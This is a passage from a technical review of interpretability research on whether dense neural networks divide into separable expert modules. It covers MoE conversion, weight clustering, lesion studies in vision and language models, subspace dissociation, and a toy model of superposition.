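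Part of the gap may come from differences in how often neurons fire. The co-activation formula doesn't correct for these differences, so two neurons that fire often get a high value even if they fire independently. The program will therefore tend to group such neurons into the same experts, and running those experts on every input covers much of the activity. The converted T5-Small is consistent with this. It ran 20 percent of its experts on each input, but some experts ran on more than 80 percent of inputs and others on fewer than 10 percent. A split that sorted neurons only by how often they fire would be a fairer baseline than a random one.

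Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that in the last encoder layer (the encoder is the half of T5 that reads the text), the inputs of a seldom-used expert resembled each other much more than they resembled the inputs of other experts. For the most frequently used experts, the two similarities hardly differed. The researchers concluded that the model has some general experts and some input-specific ones that "are seldom used and may work in specific domains or tasks". But every input in this test was a film review, so few rare subjects could appear, and a frequency of 10 percent is far above the frequencies that would concern an auditor.

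### Groups in gated models

T5 uses ReLU, but BERT's neurons rarely output exactly zero, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced BERT's activation function with ReLU and briefly retrained the model before splitting it into experts. The model then needed 30 to 40 percent of its neurons to keep 97 percent of its performance.

*ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits newer, gated models into experts without retraining. It records the neurons' gate activations on five examples from each of 42 tasks. In each layer, the neurons with the highest average activation form a shared part that runs on every token, and it clusters the rest by activation pattern into experts of equal size. The router scores each expert using the average of its neurons' gate weights, so it needs no training either.

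Llama 3 8B averaged 72.8 percent on five standard tests, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 75.2. When Zhao and colleagues switched off a quarter of the neurons in groups, chosen separately for each token, the averages fell to 60.4 and 67.0. When they instead kept the half of the neurons with the strongest gates for each token, without grouping them, the averages were 68.2 and 72.9. Switching off a quarter of the neurons in groups therefore lowered accuracy roughly three times as much as switching off half of them individually.

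So these models use their neurons sparsely, but the neurons a token needs don't fit neatly into the groups. Some of the loss may come from the router. In T5-Large, a similar untrained router, which scored each co-activation group by its average incoming weights, reached 71.0 percent on RACE, compared with 79.0 percent for the learned router. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that findings from T5 hold for current models.

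Further training recovers some of the loss. Zhao and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 7B into a model that uses a quarter of its MLP weights per token and trained it on 200 billion more tokens. The converted model averaged 63.5 percent on eight tests, compared with 72.5 percent for the original. After that much training, the experts are partly a product of the conversion, so they are weaker evidence about the dense model.

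### What the groups do

A group of neurons that fire together may still have no recognisable function. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, therefore tried to match groups to functions. They used the MoEfication split only to label neurons and left the network's computation unchanged. In the main analysis, each encoder layer of T5 had 16 groups.

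They wrote 576 yes-or-no tests. Of these, 529 are about which of two senses a word has in a sentence, 39 are about whether a stated fact is correct (one test for each type of fact), and 8 come from language tasks such as SST-2. For each neuron, they measured how well its highest activation in a text separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. In every layer, the best 1 percent of neurons on a test counted as specialists for it. A group counted as a functional expert for word senses, facts or tasks if it contained more of the relevant specialists than expected by chance, at a significance threshold of 0.001.

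| Share of groups that are functional experts in T5 | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Random groups, same trained neurons | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Random groups, untrained network | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At that threshold, the test should flag about 0.1 percent of random groups, but for word senses it flagged a quarter of the random groups. This is because it treats the 529 word-sense tests as independent, although the same neurons do well on many of them. Without the random control, 33.8 percent would have looked like strong evidence of specialisation. With the control, the excess is modest for word senses and large for tasks. Specialists were 3.3 times as common in the functional experts for tasks as they would be if spread evenly.

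Zhang, Zeng and colleagues then divided each layer into 96 smaller groups and ranked these by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four tasks. They added random noise to all the activations in the top-ranked groups of the last four encoder layers. Adding noise to 10 percent of the groups in those layers, or about 3 percent of all the groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to roughly the level of guessing. Once more than 6 percent of the neurons were noisy, adding noise to whole groups lowered accuracy more than adding it to the same number of top-ranked individual neurons. They took this as a sign that the neurons in a group cooperate.

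The experiment does not establish that the groups have separable functions, because the same noise also harmed five tasks that were not used to choose them. The groups evidently matter for many tasks, so the result is not a double dissociation. Noise is also more disruptive than ablation because it activates silent neurons, so a noisy group can spoil an answer that didn't depend on it.

### When the groups settle

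Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained a T5-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. For each small test, they ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers, then checked how closely the rankings matched from one copy to the next. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training for groups, and after about 75 percent for single neurons. They concluded that a transformer first develops a coarse modular structure and then develops the functions of individual neurons.

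An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron, so even arbitrary groups might settle earlier than single neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues checked this with random groups, which settled more slowly than the real ones. That supports their conclusion, but the control may be too weak, because random groups all have similar averages and small changes are enough to reorder them. The real groups also came from the finished model, so the result suggests that neurons which end up together already had related roles early in training. It doesn't show that anyone could have found the groups at that stage.

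### Fine-tuning with the groups switched on

If the groups are real, they might also be useful. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) split one or two late layers of a dense model into 64 experts, ran 16 or 32 of them per token, and fine-tuned the result. They mostly used LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They put these matrices in the attention part, so the MLP weights stayed unchanged.

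The gains were consistent but small. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. Llama-30B, split into 256 experts, improved from 56.18 to 57.11 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. T5-Base improved more when trained on six tasks at once, from 65.7 to 73.3, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from one pronoun-resolution task, where accuracy rose from 34.6 to 63.5 percent.

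Qiu and colleagues traced the benefit to training. Almost all of the gain remained when they merged the experts back into a dense layer after fine-tuning, but there was no gain on average when they fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way and split it afterwards. They suggest that the router leaves out neurons that would otherwise interfere with learning the new task.

Random groups scored 0.11 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit depends on how the neurons are grouped. But in the BERT-Large analysis, the selected experts contained only about 43 percent of the active neurons. Qiu and colleagues formed groups by clustering the neurons' incoming weights and routed by each group's average. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried a close variant of this method on T5-Large, it did worse than random groups with the same kind of router on SST-2 (86.7 against 90.3 percent) and MNLI (66.3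 against 75.9). Converting more layers didn't help either. With every second layer converted, GPT2-XL scored 78.2 on five tasks, against 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Grouping can thus improve fine-tuning slightly even if the groups capture only part of what the layer does.

### Two theorems about imitation

Every converted layer so far has started from the original neurons. Boix-Adsera dropped this restriction and asked whether a newly trained MoE layer can imitate a dense layer while using fewer active neurons. Two theorems give conditions under which this should be possible for an MoE with $m$ experts, where a router picks $k$ experts for each input and weights them equally.

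The negative theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, with no preferred direction and an average squared length of 1. The layer to imitate returns its input unchanged. If the active experts have fewer than $d/2$ neurons in total, and the number of possible expert choices, counted as $m^k$, is at most $e^{cd}$, then any such MoE has a mean squared error above $c'$. The positive constants $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on $d$, $m$ or $k$.

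The proof divides the input space into regions, one for each set of experts that the router can choose. Within a region, the MoE is an ordinary MLP with fewer than $d/2$ neurons. Each neuron measures the input along one direction, so the layer has no information about the input along at least half of the dimensions and cannot return it. The only exception would be a region so thin that its inputs hardly vary in the unmeasured directions. Gaussian noise rarely falls into such a region, and there are too few regions for the thin ones to cover much of the space.

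The positive theorem assumes sparse inputs instead of noise. Each input has length at most 1 and combines just $k$ directions from a dictionary of $m$. The directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and a small number $\gamma$ measures how far they are from exactly so. For any linear layer $f(x)=Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights, some MoE with $m$ single-neuron experts, $k$ of them active, has an output within $\gamma\lVert A\rVert$ of $f(x)$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Boix-Adsera expects $\gamma$ to be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the error should shrink as the dimension $d$ grows.

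This proof constructs the MoE directly. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th dictionary direction, scaled to length 1, and let expert $i$ compute $kA v_i(v_i\cdot x)$. The router picks the $k$ experts whose directions make up the input and gives each a weight of $1/k$, which cancels the factor $k$. The output is

$$\sum_{i\in S(x)}A v_i(v_i\cdot x)=A\sum_{i\in S(x)}v_i(v_i\cdot x)\approx Ax$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts. The last step holds because a vector is the sum of its projections onto directions at right angles, and nearly so if the angles are nearly right.

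Suppose a layer with $d=4$ must return its input, and the only inputs are the four standard basis vectors $e_1=(1,0,0,0)$ to $e_4=(0,0,0,1)$. Expert $i$ copies the $i$-th number and outputs zeros elsewhere. For $e_3=(0,0,1,0)$, the router picks expert 3, which returns $(0,0,1,0)$ using one active neuron. A dense MLP needs at least four neurons, because its outputs have to span all four dimensions. Using experts therefore reduces the number of active neurons by a factor of four here and a factor of $d$ in general. But for an input without this structure, such as $(0.5,-0.7,0.3,0.4)$, the best single expert returns $(0,-0.7,0,0)$ and loses about half of the squared length.

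Boix-Adsera extends the positive theorem to certain polynomial functions, using wider experts when the dictionary directions interact in more complicated ways. The theorem assumes that the router finds the right experts. Boix-Adsera thinks a simple router can do this because sparse autoencoders find active dictionary entries by applying one linear step and then choosing the entries with the highest scores.

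The proof works for any matrix $A$, even a random, untrained one, so the sparsity comes entirely from the inputs.

### Imitating three real layers

Boix-Adsera tested the idea on the middle MLP layers of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Running Wikipedia text through the earlier layers of each model produced about 4 million input vectors for training and 200,000 for testing. New "student" layers then learned to reproduce the original layer's outputs on these vectors, a procedure called distillation.

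Some students were dense MLPs of various widths. The others were MoE layers with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, plus an always-active shared part with as many neurons as there were active experts. A student with 256 active neurons therefore had 128 active experts and 128 shared neurons. Boix-Adsera scored each student by the share of the variance in the original layer's outputs that it did not explain.

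The MoE students were clearly more accurate than dense students with the same number of active neurons. For Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, an MoE student sometimes matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. In the control with matched Gaussian noise, the MoE students had no significant advantage, as the theorems predict.

The always-on neurons improve the imitation but aren't necessary for it, which matters because a mixture should not need them. In Pythia-70M, an MoE student with 256 active experts and no shared neurons left 3.0 percent of the variance unexplained, against 2.3 percent for the version with half of each. Boix-Adsera attributes the shared neurons' benefit to easier training, because a pure MoE with the same number of active neurons could represent everything the mixed version can.

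Counting active neurons leaves out the router, which runs in full on every token. For Pythia-70M, the router compresses each input to 128 numbers before it scores the experts, so scoring 100,000 experts uses 12.8 million weights, compared with about 2.1 million in the whole dense layer. Scoring 10,000 experts uses 1.3 million. Because the router does much of the computation needed to select experts, using one-eighth as many active neurons reduces total computation by less than a factor of eight.

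### From imitation to division

These experiments show that a sparse layer can imitate what a dense layer does on ordinary text, but not that the dense layer itself consists of specialists. The students can't be a division of the dense layer's neurons, because Pythia-70M's layer has 2,048 neurons and the smaller MoE student has more than 10,000, all with new weights. Boix-Adsera acknowledges that the method doesn't require the student to decompose the original parameters.

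The case with $d=4$ shows how far apart the two things can be. Let a dense layer have four neurons without a non-linear function, and let the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron be the same list:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

For the input $e_3$, the four activations are ½, ½, −½ and −½, and the weighted outgoing lists add up to $(0,0,1,0)$. The layer also returns the other basis vectors correctly, so it computes the same function as the four experts. But all four neurons are equally active on every input. Removing any one of them causes an error of the same size on all four inputs, and removing any two doubles the squared error on each. The MoE student reproduces the layer's output perfectly with one active neuron at a time, even though no set of neurons in the layer specialises in anything.

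This layer still has specialists, but they are directions rather than neurons. The activity pattern (½, ½, −½, −½) belongs to $e_3$ alone, and removing that direction would harm only $e_3$. A successful imitation is therefore compatible with specialist neurons, specialist subspaces, or sparse structure that lies only in the inputs. To distinguish these, researchers have to decompose the original weights or ablate parts of the original layer. An easier first check would be to distil a layer with random weights on the same real input vectors. If the MoE students had the same advantage there, the trained weights would not explain it.

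The student's score also barely depends on whether it learned rare functions. A function that matters on one token in 100,000 would affect about two of the 200,000 test vectors. If the student got the output on those tokens completely wrong, the unexplained variance would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points, assuming outputs of typical size. The best Pythia-70M student with 256 active neurons leaves 2.3 percent unexplained, so it could have missed many such functions. Boix-Adsera also replaced only one layer at a time and measured the error at that layer's output, so the results don't show how the errors would add up if every layer were replaced by a student.

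## Measuring modules by clustering and lesions

Researchers can also look for separate parts in the dense network itself. Some have looked for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. Others have removed parts of a network and recorded which abilities got worse.

### Cutting a network at its weak connections

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treated trained image classifiers as graphs. Each neuron is a node, and the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of their connecting weight. The method uses only the weights, so it needs no input data. Its forerunner, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used the same clustering technique.

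To score a division of the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, Filan and colleagues used the normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of every neuron's link strengths in the group, so links inside the group count twice. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

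Suppose neurons A and B each connect to neurons C and D in the next layer. The links A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1. For the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, the links between groups have a total strength of 2 and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. The groups {A, D} and {B, C} score 1.6. Splitting off A alone scores 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33, because all of A's links leave its group. Dividing by the volume discourages cuts that split off a single neuron.

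Checking every division of a large network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not always the best. The method uses the graph to compute a few coordinates for each neuron, so that strongly linked neurons have similar coordinates, and then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. They set the number of groups to 12. As a control, they randomly shuffled each layer's weights 50 times and clustered each shuffled network.

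The small example shows why the shuffles matter. There are six ways to arrange two strong and two weak links among these four neurons. The best n-cut is 0.4 in the two arrangements where the strong links join separate pairs of neurons, and about 1.1 in the four where they share a neuron. A third of the shuffles therefore match the original's n-cut, so 0.4 would be no evidence of learned structure.

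### Reliable but weak clusters

The table shows average results for some of the networks. A network passes if its n-cut is lower than those of all its shuffles. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of photographs. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each node in these networks is a filter channel.

| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that pass |
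|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (convolutional), CIFAR-10, with dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |

All six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. But even where the difference is reliable, the groups are only weakly separated, because most of their link strength leads to the rest of the network. In the first row, 84 percent of an average group's link strength leads out of the group, compared with 85 percent after shuffling. With dropout and pruning, the figures are 70 and 77 percent.

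The link strengths are also partly arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph without changing the function the network computes.

Several experiments tested where the clusters come from. In one, each image contained two digits side by side and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so separate groups of neurons could usefully process the two halves. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut for the sum task was 8.46, compared with 9.18 when the weights were shuffled. For the control task it was 8.92, compared with 9.04 when shuffled. So a task with parallel subtasks produces clearer clusters.

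Pruned networks trained on random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles when the set was too large to memorise (9.34 against 9.33). When there were only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised them all, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles (8.75 against 9.15). Clusterability therefore reflects learning, whereas sparse firing appears even when there is nothing to learn. But random images have no subjects or skills, so clusterability doesn't require the kind of specialists that the mixture claim describes.

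Filan and colleagues also tested an idea close to the mixture claim. They had expected clusters to arise because different regions of a network process different types of input, so a network trained on two types should be more clusterable than a network trained on either one. They mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, where the task was to count the lines. Pruned networks had an average n-cut (lower means more clusterable) of 8.88 on digits alone and 7.36 on lines alone. The mixtures had n-cuts of 7.96 and 8.26, depending on whether the two types shared labels, so they were more clusterable than the digit networks but less clusterable than the line networks. This counts against the expectation, though Filan and colleagues caution that the line pictures are artificial. The two tasks are also so simple that a network might use mostly the same computation for both.

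### Removing the clusters

A cluster of neurons may have no function of its own. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this by removing clusters and measuring the damage. They clustered each network in four ways, linking neurons by either weights or correlations between activations, and clustering either the whole network or one layer at a time. They then divided each cluster by layer, set all the weights into and out of one piece to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

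A cluster's importance is the drop in overall accuracy when it is removed. Its coherence is how much its neurons work on the same thing. One measure of coherence is the difference in accuracy loss between the image classes that removing the cluster harms most and least. For another measure, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite the whole cluster as much as possible and recorded how strongly the cluster responded.

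Two statistics summarise the comparisons between clusters and random groups. The Fisher statistic averages $-\log p$ over the clusters, where $p$ is a cluster's percentile among its random groups, counted from the top. A cluster more important than all 19 random groups contributes 3.7, one in the middle contributes about 0.7, and the average expected by chance is 0.98, so a few extreme clusters can raise the statistic a lot. The effect measure describes the average cluster. It is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 6 points and removing a random group lowers it by 4 on average, the value is 1.2.

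The table shows how many of the four clusterings passed each test.

| Network | Unusually many important clusters | Average cluster more important than random | Unusually many class-specific clusters | Unusually many clusters that one image can excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
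| VGG-16, ImageNet | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

Almost every network contains some unusually important clusters, but outside VGG-16 the average cluster is generally no more important than a random group of neurons. An important cluster also may not be specialised, since every function might need it. The class-specific measure comes closest to testing for separable function, and clusters failed this test in 18 of 20 cases. In all 20, the average effect was below 1, meaning that removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did.

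This doesn't rule out specialists, because image classes may be the wrong functions to test. A group of neurons that detects curves, for example, would help recognize many classes. Hod and colleagues also studied a network trained on the two-digit sums, where the subtasks are known. By correlating neurons with pixels, rather than removing clusters, they found that almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image.

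Like other average scores, overall accuracy would barely change if a network lost a rare specialist. Misclassifying every image in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowers overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

### Separating directions instead of neurons

Both methods assume that a module is a set of neurons. Saha and colleagues also looked for modules among directions in a layer's activity. They apply a matrix $Q$ to the activity $h$ and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks:

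$$z=Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Blocks $z_A$ and $z_B$ correspond to the two functions under study, and $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. The three levels of the hierarchy differ in their constraints on $Q$.

At the unit level, $Q$ only reorders the neurons. Gradient training can't choose between discrete orders, so Saha and colleagues trained a soft version, a matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one, and then replaced it with the nearest true reordering. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ is a rotation. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $M$ and sets $Q=\exp(M-M^{\top})$, which is always a rotation. At the linear level, $Q=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^{\top}$, which rotates the space, stretches it by positive factors $s$ and rotates it again. Saha and colleagues tried to keep the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest,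 within bounds.

Suppose function A's signal runs along (1, 0) and function B's along (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. No rotation can give each signal its own coordinate, because rotation preserves the angle between them and the coordinate axes are perpendicular. Deleting the direction (1, 0) removes A's signal but also reduces B's to (0, 0.6). A general linear map can use the two signal directions as coordinates, so that setting A's coordinate to zero leaves B's signal intact.

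For networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ so that a simple linear readout of $z_A$ could give the right answers on task A, and a readout of $z_B$ those on task B. Then they ran the network with one block set to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\bigl(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\,0\bigr)$$

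The selective drop $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is removed, and the collateral drop $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy it loses when the other block is removed. The index uses the smaller of the two selective drops and the larger of the two collateral drops, so a highly selective lesion of one block cannot compensate for a poorly selective lesion of the other.

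In one experiment, networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Accuracy averaged 87.2 percent on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered it to 50.8 percent on motion and 83.6 percent on colour, while removing the colour block lowered it to 84.6 percent on motion and 55.8 percent on colour. For motion and colour respectively, the selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral drops are 0.026 and 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the index would be only about 0.37 even for a perfect dissociation.

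### Where recurrent networks divide

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained 256-neuron recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. The table also includes the motion and colour networks, which used tanh.

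| Level | Softplus, two of 11 tasks | Tanh, two of 11 tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Sorting the neurons is enough in the softplus networks, where the activity of 74 percent of them varied much more during one task than during the other. In the tanh networks, only 30 percent were specialised in this way, and removing them harmed both tasks equally. Even a trained search for a better sorting reached only 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear dissociation.

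These results are causal because the lesions changed what the running networks did. The tanh networks therefore show that a network can have separable subspaces without separable sets of neurons. How far this applies to large language models is uncertain, since the networks tested are tiny and receive an explicit signal that identifies the current task.

The search procedure slightly favours the looser levels. Saha and colleagues started the linear search from the finished rotation and kept the version from each search with the best estimate of selective damage, so a looser map could never score below its starting point on that estimate. This rule might contribute to the step from 0.37 to 0.47 in the tanh networks, but it doesn't by itself produce a rise from 0.00 to 0.37.

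### Content, style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same hierarchy to pretrained vision and language models, with a different training signal. For images, they used photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings. They trained $Q$ so that pictures of the same scene in different styles were close together in the content block, and pictures of different scenes in the same style were close together in the style block. For sentences, they defined meaning using paraphrases, and syntax using sentences with the same grammatical template but different words.

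They then looked up each item's nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the style block found pictures of the same style 1.1 times as often as the content block did when $Q$ could only reorder neurons. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family showed little separation for any of these three kinds of $Q$.

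For language models, the score is the proportion by which the wrong block does worse than the right one. In GPT-2 XL, when only the nearest neighbour counted, reordering scored 0 for both syntax and meaning. A rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79. The "units" are coordinates of the penultimate layer's output, averaged over the words of a sentence, so the result is not direct evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers.

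Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that these properties "dissociate under subspace ablation", but in the vision and language experiments they tested what information each block contains, not what the model can no longer do without it. They acknowledge in their discussion that measuring the damage to behaviour is a natural next step. Until someone does, these results show that the information is separable, which is a weaker finding than separable function.

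Their own motion and colour networks carried information along directions in the activity that they barely depended on. An older method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well ($R^2=0.77$) and another that did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Can a flexible map separate anything?

One objection to the linear level is that a map that can stretch the space enough can separate almost any two signals. In two dimensions, a map with a condition number of 3 can give separate coordinates to directions 37 degrees apart, as in the example above, and one with a condition number of 10,000 can do the same for directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers of that size, although Saha and colleagues also found dissociations with much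 smaller ones.

They answered the objection with several controls, which evidently rule out flexibility alone as the source of a double dissociation in these networks. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with the same stretch factors scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share their core computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

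The controls for the vision models are less convincing. The separation of content from style disappeared when the labels were shuffled. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a picture from its category, as expected, because the content determines the category. These controls rule out separations of meaningless or overlapping properties. But if two properties vary independently and a linear readout can recover each, a linear map may be able to give them separate blocks whether or not the network processes them separately. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would help show how much of the separation is learned.

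Even where lesions have causal effects, they may not reveal fully separate specialists. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72 percent, so the tasks share part of the network.

### Lesions in language models

Two other studies removed neurons from the MLP layers of language models and measured the damage. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared each neuron's average activity on one kind of text with its activity on general text. They then removed the most selective neurons from Mistral 7B until its next-token accuracy on that kind of text fell by about 20 percent.

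Removing the neurons for computer code left accuracy at 78 percent of its original level on code and 99 percent on biology. Removing the neurons for biology left it at 78 percent on biology and 100 percent on code. These results show a double dissociation between the two sets of neurons. Not every removal was this selective. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of its original level, a far larger loss than on philosophy.

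Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored each neuron by

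$$(z^{\text{original}}-z^{\text{alternative}})\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is its activation and the derivative measures how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and the derivative is 0.5, its score is 1. A high score requires both that the neuron distinguishes the two problems and that the answer depends on it.

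They then disabled the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores for one task and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
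| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing a model's language neurons caused grammatical errors, but the model mostly still reasoned correctly. When its neurons for physical reasoning were removed instead, it reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is the strongest evidence so far that different neurons in large dense language models serve separable functions.

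Han and colleagues mainly disabled neurons by giving each one the activation it has on the other problem of the pair. This barely changes a neuron that is equally active on both problems, so the method could miss neurons that both answers depend on. But they got similar results when they set the activations to zero or to their average.

The finding doesn't contradict the zero for single units in GPT-2 XL, because syntax and meaning both belong to Han and colleagues' language domain. Model size or ability may also matter. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. They take this as a sign that the finer division reflects real computation and not the wording of the tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that can't do a task has no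 neurons that solve it.

The groups are also loose, since most of a task's top neurons aren't on the list of a typical task in the same domain. For two tasks in the same domain, the neurons on both lists made up 12.9 percent of all those on either list, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Random lists would overlap by roughly 0.05 percent, so some neurons serve several domains. Overlap is weaker evidence than the damage caused by removing neurons, because Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons for different kinds of text in an untrained copy of Mistral and found a pattern of overlaps that partly resembled the trained model's.

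None of these lesion studies tests for rarely used subnetworks. Grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning are common in ordinary text, and the researchers needed many examples of each function before they could find its neurons. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs has no such examples.

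## Whether rare inputs get machinery of their own

A language model may store a function it uses on one in 100,000 inputs differently from functions it uses often, such as grammar or arithmetic. One line of theory predicts that rare functions share neurons with other functions, while another treats every skill as a separate unit, however rare. The most direct evidence comes from studies of neurons that affect rare words.

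### The cost of sharing

Suppose a network has to store two features, A and B, in a single number $h$ and then recover both. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. Their values, $x_A$ and $x_B$, are random numbers between 0 and 1 when the features are active and 0 when they are inactive. *Toy Models of Superposition* compares two solutions. The network can store A and ignore B, or store both in superposition by setting $h=x_A-x_B$, then reading A back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and B as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

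If A is 0.6 and B is inactive, $h$ is 0.6, and the network correctly recovers 0.6 for A and 0 for B. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.2, $h$ is 0.4, and the network recovers 0.4 for A and 0 for B, so both are off by 0.2. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$.

If the network ignores B and always outputs zero for it, the expected squared error per input is $p/3$, because the square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. If the two features share, the output for each is off by the smaller of the two values when both are active. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected squared error is $2\times p^2/6=p^2/3$.

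| | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ignoring B, $p/3$ | 0.033 | 0.00033 |
| Cost of sharing, $p^2/3$ | 0.0033 | 0.00000033 |
| Ratio | 10 | 1,000 |

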